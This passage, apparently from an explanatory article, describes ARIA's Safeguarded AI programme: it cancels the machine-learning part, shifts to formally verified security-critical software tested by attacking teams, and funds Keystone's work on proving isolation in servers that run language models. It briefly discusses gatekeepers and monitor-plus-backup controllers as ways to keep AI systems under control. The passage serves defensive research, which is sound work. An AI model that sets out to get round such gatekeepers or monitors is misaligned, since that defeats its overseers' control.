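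In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, which was to receive £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

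Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, also gives a political reason. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA had also hoped that dangerous AI might not become openly available, but now considers that hope refuted. Both developments matter because a gatekeeper offers no protection from an AI system that someone runs without one.

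The programme now builds tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs at the same time. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams can also apply for money to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. Ammann cites the precedent of HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter. Systems combining a main controller, a monitor and a backup remain a later goal. For now, ARIA has moved to problems where the world model is mostly other software and hardware, which can have exact semantics.

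Some of that software runs AI models. In a June 2026 survey, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked formal-methods experts whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs (Society Speaks, *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, 2026). Keystone, an ARIA-funded project, is trying to do this for the servers that run large language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) names two dangers it addresses: attacks that make a service unavailable, and failures to keep customers' queries apart when they share a graphics processor. A proof that the server keeps these queries apart could treat the language model's answers as arbitrary, just as the limiter's proof treats the network's requests.
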